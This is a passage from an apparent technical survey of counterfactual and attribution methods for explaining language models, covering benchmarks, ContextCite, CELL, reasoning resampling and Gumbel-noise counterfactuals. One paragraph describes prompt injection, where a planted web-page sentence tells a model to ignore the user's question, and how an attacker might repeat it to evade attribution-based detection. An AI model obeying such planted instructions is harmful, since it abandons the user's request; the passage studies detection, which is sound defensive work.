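The baseline, called Approx, is much simpler. It uses a classifier to label the aspects of the original review, picks another real review that has the labels the edited version should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. Most of the published methods could not beat it, although several need access to the model's weights or training, which the baseline does not.

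### Error distance and order-faithfulness

A model that sorts texts into classes gives a probability for each class, so an effect is a list of changes in probability. Write a for the reference effect, b for the estimate and ‖a‖ for the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Abraham and colleagues measure the error in three ways:

L2 distance = ‖a − b‖
cosine distance = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
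norm difference = | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ |

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, and the norm difference compares only their sizes. Toker and colleagues, who built LIBERTy, average these two and a third distance into a single error distance. Suppose a recruitment model rates candidates as weak, possible or strong, and adding a degree to a CV changes the three probabilities by (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2).

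| Estimated effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.15, +0.05, +0.10): right direction, half the size | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2): right size, wrong direction | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0.92 |

The cosine distance can make trivial mistakes look serious. If every number in the second example were a hundred times smaller, the distance would still be 0.67, although every probability would be off by less than one percentage point. Cosine errors are therefore hard to interpret for a model that barely responds to a concept.

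Many explanation methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, so error distance would penalise them unfairly. Toker and colleagues therefore also measure order-faithfulness, which checks only whether a method ranks two changes correctly for each class. Suppose adding voluntary work to the same CV changes the probabilities by (−0.10, +0.05, +0.05). Subtracting this from the degree's effect gives (−0.20, +0.05, +0.15). A method estimates (−0.6, +0.2, +0.4) for the degree and (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1) for the voluntary work, a difference of (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). The signs of the two differences agree for two of the three classes, so the method scores 0.67 even though its estimates are much too large. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5.

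### A theorem and its premise

The measure comes from the condition that Gat and colleagues proposed for faithful explanations, and their theorem says when rewrites meet it. Let x* be the true counterfactual of a text x after a change of concept T to t′, and let x̃ be a rewrite that approximates it. The premise is that

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

The errors then vanish on average, so

E[f(x̃)] = E[f(x*)] = E[f(x) | do(T = t′)].

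The estimated average effect of each change is therefore right in expectation, and any two of them are in the right order.

The weak point is the premise that E[ε] = 0. An error that is the same for every concept, such as tidier spelling adding 0.05 to every estimate, doesn't affect the ranking, but errors that differ between concepts can change it. Suppose education has a true effect of 0.10 and gender one of 0.05. If rewrites underestimate the first by 0.03 and overestimate the second by 0.04, the estimates are 0.07 and 0.09, which puts gender first. The theorem also concerns averages over many texts, so even when its premise holds, the estimated effects of two changes to a particular text can be in the wrong order.

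### Texts from a stated causal model

CEBaB's edited reviews are guesses about what a customer would have written. To avoid such guesses, Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy by writing down a causal model and generating texts from it. Its three datasets contain interviews used to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, personal statements by job applicants, and forum posts by patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza.

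For each text, the equations produce a set of concept values, which GPT-4o turns into 300 to 350 words of prose. GPT-4o also receives a persona, such as a few facts about the nurse's life, and a template that sets the structure of the text. The persona and template represent the noise terms and make the texts more varied. The researchers set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next word, because random choices would add noise that they could not record or repeat.

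One of the published interviews is with James, a nurse on a psychiatric ward. Two of the equations behind it are

department = 0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise
violence = 0.5·(gender + department) − 0.2·(age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise,

with each result rounded to a permitted value. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. The departments run from 0 for family practice through 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry to 3 for emergency. James has a 1 for age, tenure and seniority and a 0 for race and licence. His noise terms aren't published, but 0.8 for department and 0.3 for violence would fit. The counterfactual in which James is a woman then takes four steps:

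1. Keep the noise terms, persona and template. James's department was 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry.
2. Set gender to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on gender. Department becomes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to intensive care, and in this case licence and seniority stay the same.
4. Give GPT-4o the new values with the old persona and template, and have it write the interview again.

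With these noise terms, the violence score falls from 2.0 (physical) to 1.0 (verbal). Half of the fall comes from the change of department. Someone who edited the interview to make the nurse female but left her on the psychiatric ward would get a score of 1.5 and miss that half.

GPT-4o wrote the whole interview again, so the new version also differs in ways that the equations don't explain. James trained as a registered nurse before taking a more junior licence, whereas the female nurse trained for the junior licence from the start, and some of the questions come in a different order. If a model responds to these differences, LIBERTy counts the response as part of the effect of gender, because GPT-4o is part of the process that defines the counterfactual.

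Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" instead of gold because the texts and the process are synthetic. Thirteen annotators gave the pairs an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the second text was a counterfactual of the first. But they could find or infer only 85% of the concept values in the job applications, and we can't learn much about a model by changing a concept that the text doesn't convey.

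### The ranking reverses

Gat and colleagues had used CEBaB to compare rewrites with several kinds of matching, which looks for a similar existing text with the new value of the concept. They explained DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2, and used ChatGPT for the rewrites. Toker and colleagues explained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning them on LIBERTy's texts, and also Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they prompted without fine-tuning. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the rewrites. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

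| Where the second text comes from | CEBaB: error | LIBERTy: error | LIBERTy: order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a prompted language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match with similar meaning (sentence encoder) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match with the same predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a model fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Random match | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |

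The CEBaB figures use one match per text and the LIBERTy figures use three, so only figures in the same column can safely be compared. Rewrites were clearly the best method on CEBaB but did worse than every kind of matching on LIBERTy. The fine-tuned matcher did no better on CEBaB than picking a review at random, but it was the best method on LIBERTy.

Methods that work on a model's internals did badly. LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's internal representations, had an error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46 on the medical posts, the only dataset where it applied. ConceptSHAP, which ranks concepts only for a dataset as a whole, ordered 33–45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 78–88% for the fine-tuned matcher.

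### Why did rewrites do worse?

Toker and colleagues think that CEBaB mainly tests whether a method's edits resemble a person's. CEBaB's crowdworkers changed the text as little as they could, and a language model does the same. LIBERTy's counterfactuals instead follow equations that Gemini was not given, so Gemini's edits rely on its own assumptions about what would change.

One result on CEBaB supports the first half of this. The best rewriter was T5, which Gat and colleagues had trained on human edits. It had an error of 0.28 and did better than ChatGPT, a far larger model.

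The second half implies that rewrites should do worst where a change has many consequences, as in the interviews, where gender affects a nurse's department and licence. They should do best on the medical posts. There, most symptoms affect nothing except the text, and the other two affect only headaches, so a minimal edit is nearly always right. The results went the other way:

| Dataset | Rewrites: error | Rewrites: order-faithfulness |
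|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Job applications | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Medical posts | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Telling Gemini about the consequences didn't help much either. In a test on the job applications, a prompt that named the mediators gave an error of 0.57, while one that listed all the concepts without their roles gave 0.54. Toker and colleagues describe the first prompt as the best and use it for their main results, although the second had the lower error. The difference is too small to change the overall ranking, but it suggests that failing to account for consequences is not the main problem.

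Another possible reason is that the benchmark favours texts from its own source. GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the candidate matches, using the same stock of personas and templates, whereas each rewrite is a GPT-4o text that Gemini has edited. Toker and colleagues count the matches' closeness to the original process as a strength of matching, and it would be one for a recruiter with thousands of real applications. But CEBaB's matches also came from the same website as its original reviews, and they did worse than rewrites.

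For a third benchmark, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit tweets so that they seemed to come from, say, a farmer or a teenager, and used these edits as references. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Editing therefore did better on both benchmarks with edited references, regardless of the editor, while matching with freshly written texts did better on the benchmark with freshly written references. The criticism of CEBaB thus seems to apply to LIBERTy as well. Having GPT-4o do the rewriting, or taking the matches from another model, would show how much the shared source matters.

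The fine-tuned matcher also benefits from being a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the models it explains. Its error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa-v3, about 0.27 for T5, 0.39 for Qwen2.5, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The average of 0.34 therefore understates the error to expect when explaining a large commercial model. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applications, rewrites had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best matching method.

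Llama 3.1 also makes the rewrites look worse than they were. On the medical posts, the rewrites' order-faithfulness for this model was 0.10, far below guessing. Most likely the rewrites often left Llama's output unchanged, and a difference of zero has no sign to compare with the reference. Without Llama, the fine-tuned matcher still scores higher, averaging 0.78 over the three datasets against 0.54 for the rewrites.

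Even the better methods can miss the effects an auditor most wants to find. Work experience, education and race were the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applications. Rewrites correctly identified the first two but ranked socioeconomic status third, and the fine-tuned matcher ranked age third. An auditor who looked only at the top three from either method would have missed race.

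### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also use LIBERTy's pairs to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in the model's class probabilities and average the total over texts, giving a number between 0 and 2. The last row of the table gives the concept's effect on the label itself, according to the equations.

| | Interviews: race | Interviews: gender | Interviews: age | Interviews: department | Jobs: race | Jobs: gender | Jobs: age | Jobs: experience |
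|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o generally responded less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models did. Toker and colleagues attribute this to post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

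The table contains exceptions. In the interviews, race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than any other model's, and more than it affected the label. Llama 3.1 responded about equally weakly to everything in the interviews, including the department, so its low figures don't show that it was especially insensitive to demographics. In the job applications, certificates (0.23) and voluntary work (0.25) affected GPT-4o's predictions almost as little as gender did.

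A simpler explanation for some of the low figures is that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were not trained on LIBERTy's texts, so there was no reason to expect their predictions to follow its invented equations, in which older nurses face less violence. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would better show whether developers had reduced its sensitivity.

GPT-4o's high figure for race, 0.72, also needs careful interpretation because it is a total effect, which includes any changes that race causes in other concepts. The race codes run from 0 to 3, so changing a nurse's race can add up to 1.2 to the department equation, compared with 0.5 for gender. GPT-4o responds strongly to department, so much of the 0.72 may come from nurses whose department changed along with their race. In the job applications, race also affects the other concepts, but only through education. Testing whether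 GPT-4o responds to race itself would require texts in which the nurse's race changes but her department, licence and seniority stay the same.

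## Explaining systems that generate text

A classifier returns a label or a score, so an analyst can measure the effect of changing an input by subtracting one output from the other. Many language models write free text instead. Suppose a lender has one write a short assessment of each applicant, and for our applicant it writes "The risk is low, because she has a guarantor." When an analyst removes the guarantor's letter and resubmits the file, the model writes "Her income is stable, so the risk is low." The verdict is the same, but the reason and most of the words are different, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a change before measuring one.

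Text generators also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Suppose the verdict is "low" with probability 0.6, "medium" with probability 0.3 and "high" with probability 0.1. Two runs with identical prompts will disagree 54% of the time. Now suppose that adding a note about loans she has repaid changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A run with the note and a run without it will disagree 48% of the time. Across many such applicants, running each version once would therefore show fewer changed verdicts than running the prompt without the note twice, even though the note raises the share of "low" verdicts by 20 percentage points. A safer method is to run each prompt many times and compare the share of each verdict.

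An analyst can remove nearly all the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. But Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats a model at a different setting as in effect a different model, and the lender wants to know about the model at the setting it uses.

### Turning text into a number

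There are three main kinds of quantity to measure:

| Quantity | What the analyst needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | The model's probability for each word of a given text | The same message in other words; what the model would write instead |
| Similarity between the new answer and the original | A formula or second model that compares texts | A small edit that reverses the meaning |
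| A judged property, such as the verdict or the tone | A person or model to judge it | Every other change, and any mistakes by the judge |

The first has the advantage that the model doesn't have to write anything new. The original answer stays fixed, and the analyst calculates how likely the model would be to write it from the changed prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), so it is tiny for long answers. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.5%. Analysts therefore often average the logarithms:

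score(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yt | x, earlier tokens of y),

where x is the changed prompt and y is the original answer, with ℓ tokens.

Many companies that sell access to language models return only text. A customer could run the changed prompt repeatedly and count how often the original answer comes back, but an answer with a probability of 0.5% would appear about once in 200 runs. Counting is practical only when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions.

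*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared several substitutes for probabilities that need only the text. BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare the words of two texts by meaning, came closest to reproducing the explanations based on probabilities. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, significantly more people thought BERTScore gave the better explanations of a model's summaries. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only which explanations people found convincing. They recommend using probabilities when they are available, because explanations based on them did well on every evaluation measure they used.

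Similarity is a risky measure for the lender, because adding "not" to a verdict barely changes the wording. A natural language inference model is better suited to detecting the difference, because it judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include one among their measures. If the generator is random, the analyst also needs to know how similar two answers to the unchanged prompt would be.

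### Which passage led to the answer?

Language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of the documents led a model to write a particular statement. A passage can lead a model to write a statement without supporting it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the documents supports it.

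Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
3. Calculate p, the probability that the model would write the original statement from what is left.
4. Do this 32 to 256 times, and fit the formula log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w1v1 + … + wdvd, where vi is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it didn't.

The weight wi is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is a better target for a linear formula than p itself, because p must stay between 0 and 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with a lasso regression, which sets many of them to zero. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough to score 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the response. Such a small number of queries can suffice only if few sentences matter, which was usually the case in the Llama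 3 8B summaries and answers they examined.

Removing sentences at random can also detect the causes of overdetermined answers. Suppose two letters in the applicant's file mention her guarantor, and the model gives its original assessment with a probability of 95% if at least one letter is present and 5% otherwise. Random removals include cases where both are missing, so an ordinary linear fit to the log-odds gives each letter a weight of 2.9. The weights would be the same if the probability were 95% only when both letters were present, so these scores, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two cases.

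Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, both from 2024, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news articles. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. With only 32 queries, their method matched or beat the alternatives, which included both removing one sentence at a time and scoring sentences by how close they were in meaning to the statement. Attention weights, the internal numbers that show how much a model draws on each token, did nearly as well for Llama but badly for Phi-3-mini.

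When the statement comes from the middle of a longer response, the method holds the earlier part of the response fixed. The score then measures only the input's direct effect on the statement, which can be misleading. Suppose a summary first names the winner of an election and then describes her as the next president. The article's report of the result led to both statements. But with the first statement fixed, the model can get the winner's name from its own summary, so removing the report from the article may barely affect the probability of the second statement.

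The scores can be used to find hidden instructions. An attacker can plant a sentence on a web page that tells any language model reading it to ignore the user's question and write something else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of these attacks, and in both the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. An attacker who knew about this check might repeat the instruction to avoid detection. If any one copy is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%, as with the letters, five copies would get an average weight of only 0.4 each, because at least one copy nearly always remains after the random removals.

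MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also works with text-only measures. Its best-performing version, C-LIME, fits a linear formula too, but changes only a few parts of the document at a time, so the inputs stay closer to the original. It scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. In one example, this traced the word "motorway" in a summary to "M54", the road's name in the article.

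The number of queries is proportional to the number of parts. At ten queries per part, scoring a 30-sentence article by sentence takes 300 queries. Splitting three of the sentences into eight phrases each gives 51 parts, which take another 510 queries. If the article has 600 words, scoring each word separately would take 6,000.

The table shows how much the output changed as the researchers removed the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the input, so higher numbers are better. PartitionSHAP is the standard method for text in the SHAP package.

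| Task and model | C-LIME | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Answers to questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP in every comparison, but the difference was clear only for DistilBART, a small model with 306 million parameters. For Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters from which the researchers could get only text, the simple method of changing one part of the input at a time did worse than PartitionSHAP.

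Removing text can also create off-distribution inputs, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found when they deleted words. Removing whole sentences is probably less disruptive, but it can still leave a pronoun such as "she" without the sentence that names the person.

### Small changes that produce a different answer

A score for the guarantor's letter doesn't tell the analyst what the model would have written without it. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for a slightly different prompt that leads to a clearly different response. If x is the original prompt and M(x) the model's response, they solve

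minimise distance(x, x′), subject to g(x, M(x), M(x′)) ≥ δ.

This is the search for the nearest counterfactual with a new condition. A classifier's label either changes or it doesn't, but here the user has to choose a function g that measures the relevant difference between two responses, and a threshold δ. Luss and colleagues try three choices of g:

- Contradiction: the probability that the new response contradicts the original, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself. Both come from a natural language inference model.
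- Preference: how much less helpful the new response is as an answer to the original prompt, according to a model trained to predict which responses people prefer.
- Dissimilarity: a score that is high when the prompts share many words and the responses share few.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B responded to a prompt about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. When the prompt asked only about conservatism, the model contradicted its original response. In another example, the model gave an uninformative answer when asked about the worst part of its job, but an informative answer when asked about the most important part.

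The simpler of the two search methods replaces each word in turn with one suggested by another language model, keeps the replacement that scores highest, and repeats this with the remaining words until the score reaches the threshold. This takes up to 210 queries for a 20-word prompt and up to 80,200 for a 400-word document. The second method, CELL, therefore caps the number of queries. It starts from several altered prompts, tries a few further changes to each, and then uses its remaining queries on the most promising prompts.

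The table gives CELL's results on 500 prompts about moral questions. Edit distances are relative to the length of the prompt.

| Model and size of each replacement | Less helpful response: found | Edit distance | Contradictory response: found | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one word | 89% | 0.16 | 58% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two words | 95% | 0.21 | 71% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one word | 88% | 0.17 | 66% | 0.19 |
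| Llama 3.1 70B, two words | 95% | 0.22 | 79% | 0.25 |

Luss and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B itself to edit each prompt so that the response would contradict the original one. Depending on the temperature, this worked for 12–15% of prompts, compared with 75–85% for CELL. But Llama was given only one attempt and no scores. As with rewritten film reviews, generating several edits and testing each would probably narrow the gap.

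Searching can also produce false successes when responses are random. Suppose a second run of the unchanged prompt would contradict the first 5% of the time. If the search tries 30 edits that make no difference, there is a 79% chance that at least one will appear to reverse the answer. CELL's success rate rose from 75% at a temperature of 0.25 to 84% at 1.75, and chance reversals may account for some of the increase. An analyst can check whether a reversal is real by running both the original and the edited prompt another 20 times and comparing how often each kind of answer appears.

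### Resampling a model's own reasoning

Many recent language models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so an analyst can study its effect by changing it, as with a passage in the prompt. *Thought Anchors* uses the model itself to generate the replacements. The analyst cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence.

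*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of continuations that end in answer a under the two conditions. This can detect effects that accuracy misses. Suppose that with the sentence, 50% of continuations reach the right answer, 40% reach one wrong answer and 10% another, and that without it the two wrong answers swap shares. Accuracy is 50% either way, but the divergence is 0.42.

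The study used two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at a temperature of 0.6. In both, sentences that organise the reasoning affected the answers more than sentences that carry out calculations. This may be partly because a model that skips a calculation can do it in the next sentence, whereas a different plan leads to different calculations.

Resampling has an advantage over deletion because the model might really have written the new sentences. However, it measures a total effect, since everything after the cut can change. A sentence that corrects a mistake will get a low score if the model would usually have corrected the mistake later anyway, even if that sentence led to the right answer in this case. Some new continuations will also start by making the original sentence's point in different words, and the analyst has to exclude these to find out what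 would have happened without that point.

The method also requires a model that will continue from partly written reasoning. The method shows how the written sentences affect the answer, but not whether they accurately describe how the model reached it.

### What would the model have written?

How often a model gives each answer shows what it tends to do. A refused applicant may instead want to know what the model, having called her risk "medium", would have written on that occasion if her file had included the note about repaid loans. Running the model again with the note changes the random choices as well as the prompt.

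Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the random choices the same. They write the selection of each token as

token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t),

where p(t) is the token's probability and U(t) is random noise, drawn separately for every token in the vocabulary. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)), each token wins with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is now in U, so the analyst can change the prompt, recompute the probabilities and reuse the old noise. For the verdict on our applicant, this could give:

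| | "low" | "medium" | "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Its logarithm | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Sum | −0.41 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Probability with the note | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Its logarithm | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Sum with the same noise | −0.12 | −1.10 | −2.00 |

"Medium" has the largest sum without the note and "low" has the largest with it, so the note would have changed this verdict.

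For a longer text, the calculation continues token by token. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates the statement that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new noise, the continuation is a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original noise, the continuation is that purple is the colour of lavender. Their implementation on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B stores only the state of the random number generator at each step, from which it can regenerate the noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

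If nobody stored the noise, an analyst who knows the model's probabilities can still infer something about it from the text. From the verdict "medium", the analyst can tell that its noise was fairly high compared with that of "low", but not exactly how high. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, draw noise values consistent with the original text, then use them to generate counterfactuals. They edit the model's internals instead of the prompt, to see how the same text would have turned out. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, narrowly targeted edits had wider effects. For example, edits concerning gender also changed unrelated text.

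Beckers objects that these methods turn a random system into a deterministic one, because once the noise is an input, the prompt and the noise together fix the output. But many sampling mechanisms produce the same probabilities and differ in what they would have output if the prompt had been different. A common mechanism draws a single random number between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order, and outputs the token at which the total first exceeds that number. The table gives the probability of each verdict with the note, given that the verdict without it was "medium".

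| How the model chooses | "low" | "medium" | "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, stored (values above) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel noise, inferred from the verdict | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| One random number; order low, medium, high | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One random number; order low, high, medium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New run with the note | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Nobody could tell the first four mechanisms apart by submitting prompts, because each gives every verdict with the right probability. Whether the note could have led to "high" depends on the order in which the software lists the words, which seems irrelevant to the applicant. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues also recognise that the probabilities alone don't determine the answer, so they have to choose a mechanism.

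A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic program, so one could argue that there is a fact about what the model would have written in response to another prompt. Beckers thinks that taking this literally leads to absurd results. If the program uses the time of day as its starting value, what the model would have written depends on exactly when someone would have submitted the other prompt, which isn't what people mean to ask about.

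Beckers's alternative, in the last row of the table, is to submit the new prompt and treat the output as something the model might have written. Running the prompt repeatedly gives the probabilities of different outputs. In this account the choice of each token is truly random, so the original verdict doesn't help determine what would have happened after a different prompt. The method works on any black-box model, whereas the noise-based methods require control of the sampler or access to the token probabilities.

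Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it keeps the counterfactual text similar to the original. It guarantees that the model won't switch from the original token to another unless the new prompt makes the other token more likely relative to the original one. In our example, both "low" and "high" have become more likely relative to "medium", so this rule allows any verdict. Yet inferring the noise raises the probability of "medium" from 0.10 to 0.33. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always favours the token the model originally chose. Beckers argues that such extra effects come from the choice of Gumbel noise and have no clear justification. Anyone who wants the rule can apply it directly, by excluding the outputs it forbids and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

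The rule can be undesirable. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and changing the prompt doesn't affect the probabilities. If the model picked 1 with the original prompt, the rule implies that it would certainly have picked 1 with the changed prompt too. Beckers notes that a preference for the original output makes counterfactual explanations needlessly hard to find, because such explanations require a different output.

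Sharing noise between runs is still statistically useful when an analyst wants an average effect. Averaged over many runs, shared and fresh noise give the same answer, because each output taken alone has the right probability either way. But sharing the noise removes differences unrelated to the prompt. Two runs of the same prompt always agree, instead of disagreeing 54% of the time, and adding the note changes 22% of verdicts. Estimating the note's effect on the share of "low" verdicts to a given precision takes 400 pairs of runs with shared noise and 1,000 without. Beckers accepts this kind of use and cites later work by Chatzi's group that uses shared noise to compare the quality of language models with fewer samples.

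The savings are probably smaller for long texts. Chatzi and colleagues match the noise by position, so one extra word near the start of the new text gives every later word the noise from a different position in the original. Many systems also restrict the model to its most likely tokens, and the guarantee about switching may then fail.

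## Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

Searching for a small change to the input that reverses a language model's answer can take hundreds of queries. An analyst can instead ask the model for such a change in one query. For example, if the model has refused a loan, the analyst can ask it to edit the application into one it would have approved. The reply is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

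The reply is only a prediction of what the model would do, so the analyst tests it by submitting the changed application in a new conversation. In the old conversation, the input would still include the first decision and the request to reverse it, which could affect the result.

Suppose the model follows the earlier rule that salary plus five times balance must reach 225,000, and the applicant again has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000. If the model proposes a salary of 500,000, the answer is valid, but she learns almost nothing from it. If it proposes a balance of 26,000, the change is small, but her total is only 205,000 and the model would refuse her again. A balance of 30,000 would be a useful answer, but the model must predict its own threshold to give it.

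An early test of such replies, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that their reliability depended heavily on the model and dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between runs, as its answers can, so a single test is weak evidence either way. Beckers would therefore check the reply against repeated runs of the changed prompt.

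### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Checking whether a reply is minimal requires finding the nearest input that would have changed the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this by using tables small enough to test every possible input. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, then looked up the nearest person for whom the model gave the other answer. The other two tasks used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million, and a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease.

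To measure distance, they divided the change in each of the p columns by that column's full range and took the average:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xk − x′k| / rangek
excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, nearest input with the other answer).

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma earns below $50,000, but would predict above $50,000 if she had an associate's degree, which is four levels higher. If that is the nearest change that flips the prediction, its distance is (0 + 4/23)/2 = 0.09. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is (15/79 + 6/23)/2 = 0.23, so the excess is 0.14.

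The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, the newest dating from April 2025. In one prompt they asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, and in the other they asked for the smallest such change and explained the distance formula. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated from valid replies only.

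| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the first prompt, o3's replies were always valid, but they overshot by 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 of the full range in the three tasks. When asked to change a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time. Almost any model would predict a high price for a house of 10,000 square feet with four floors, so this reply shows very little about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

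With the second prompt, most replies changed the input too little to cross the boundary. The share of o3's replies that were valid fell to 50%, 40% and 32%. Excess distances were low partly because of selection, since a tiny change can be valid only if the original input was already close to the boundary. By a stricter measure, replies matched a nearest input exactly 3% of the time on average with the first prompt and 15% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

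A counterfactual that changes the input too little is probably more harmful than one that changes it too much. If a model outputs that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed its prediction, a doctor may treat the patient as a borderline case even though the model would still have predicted heart disease at much lower values.

### Why the replies miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models give invalid replies because they have no stable boundary to describe. They had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then gave them to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91% of its invalid replies remained invalid under all 50 versions.

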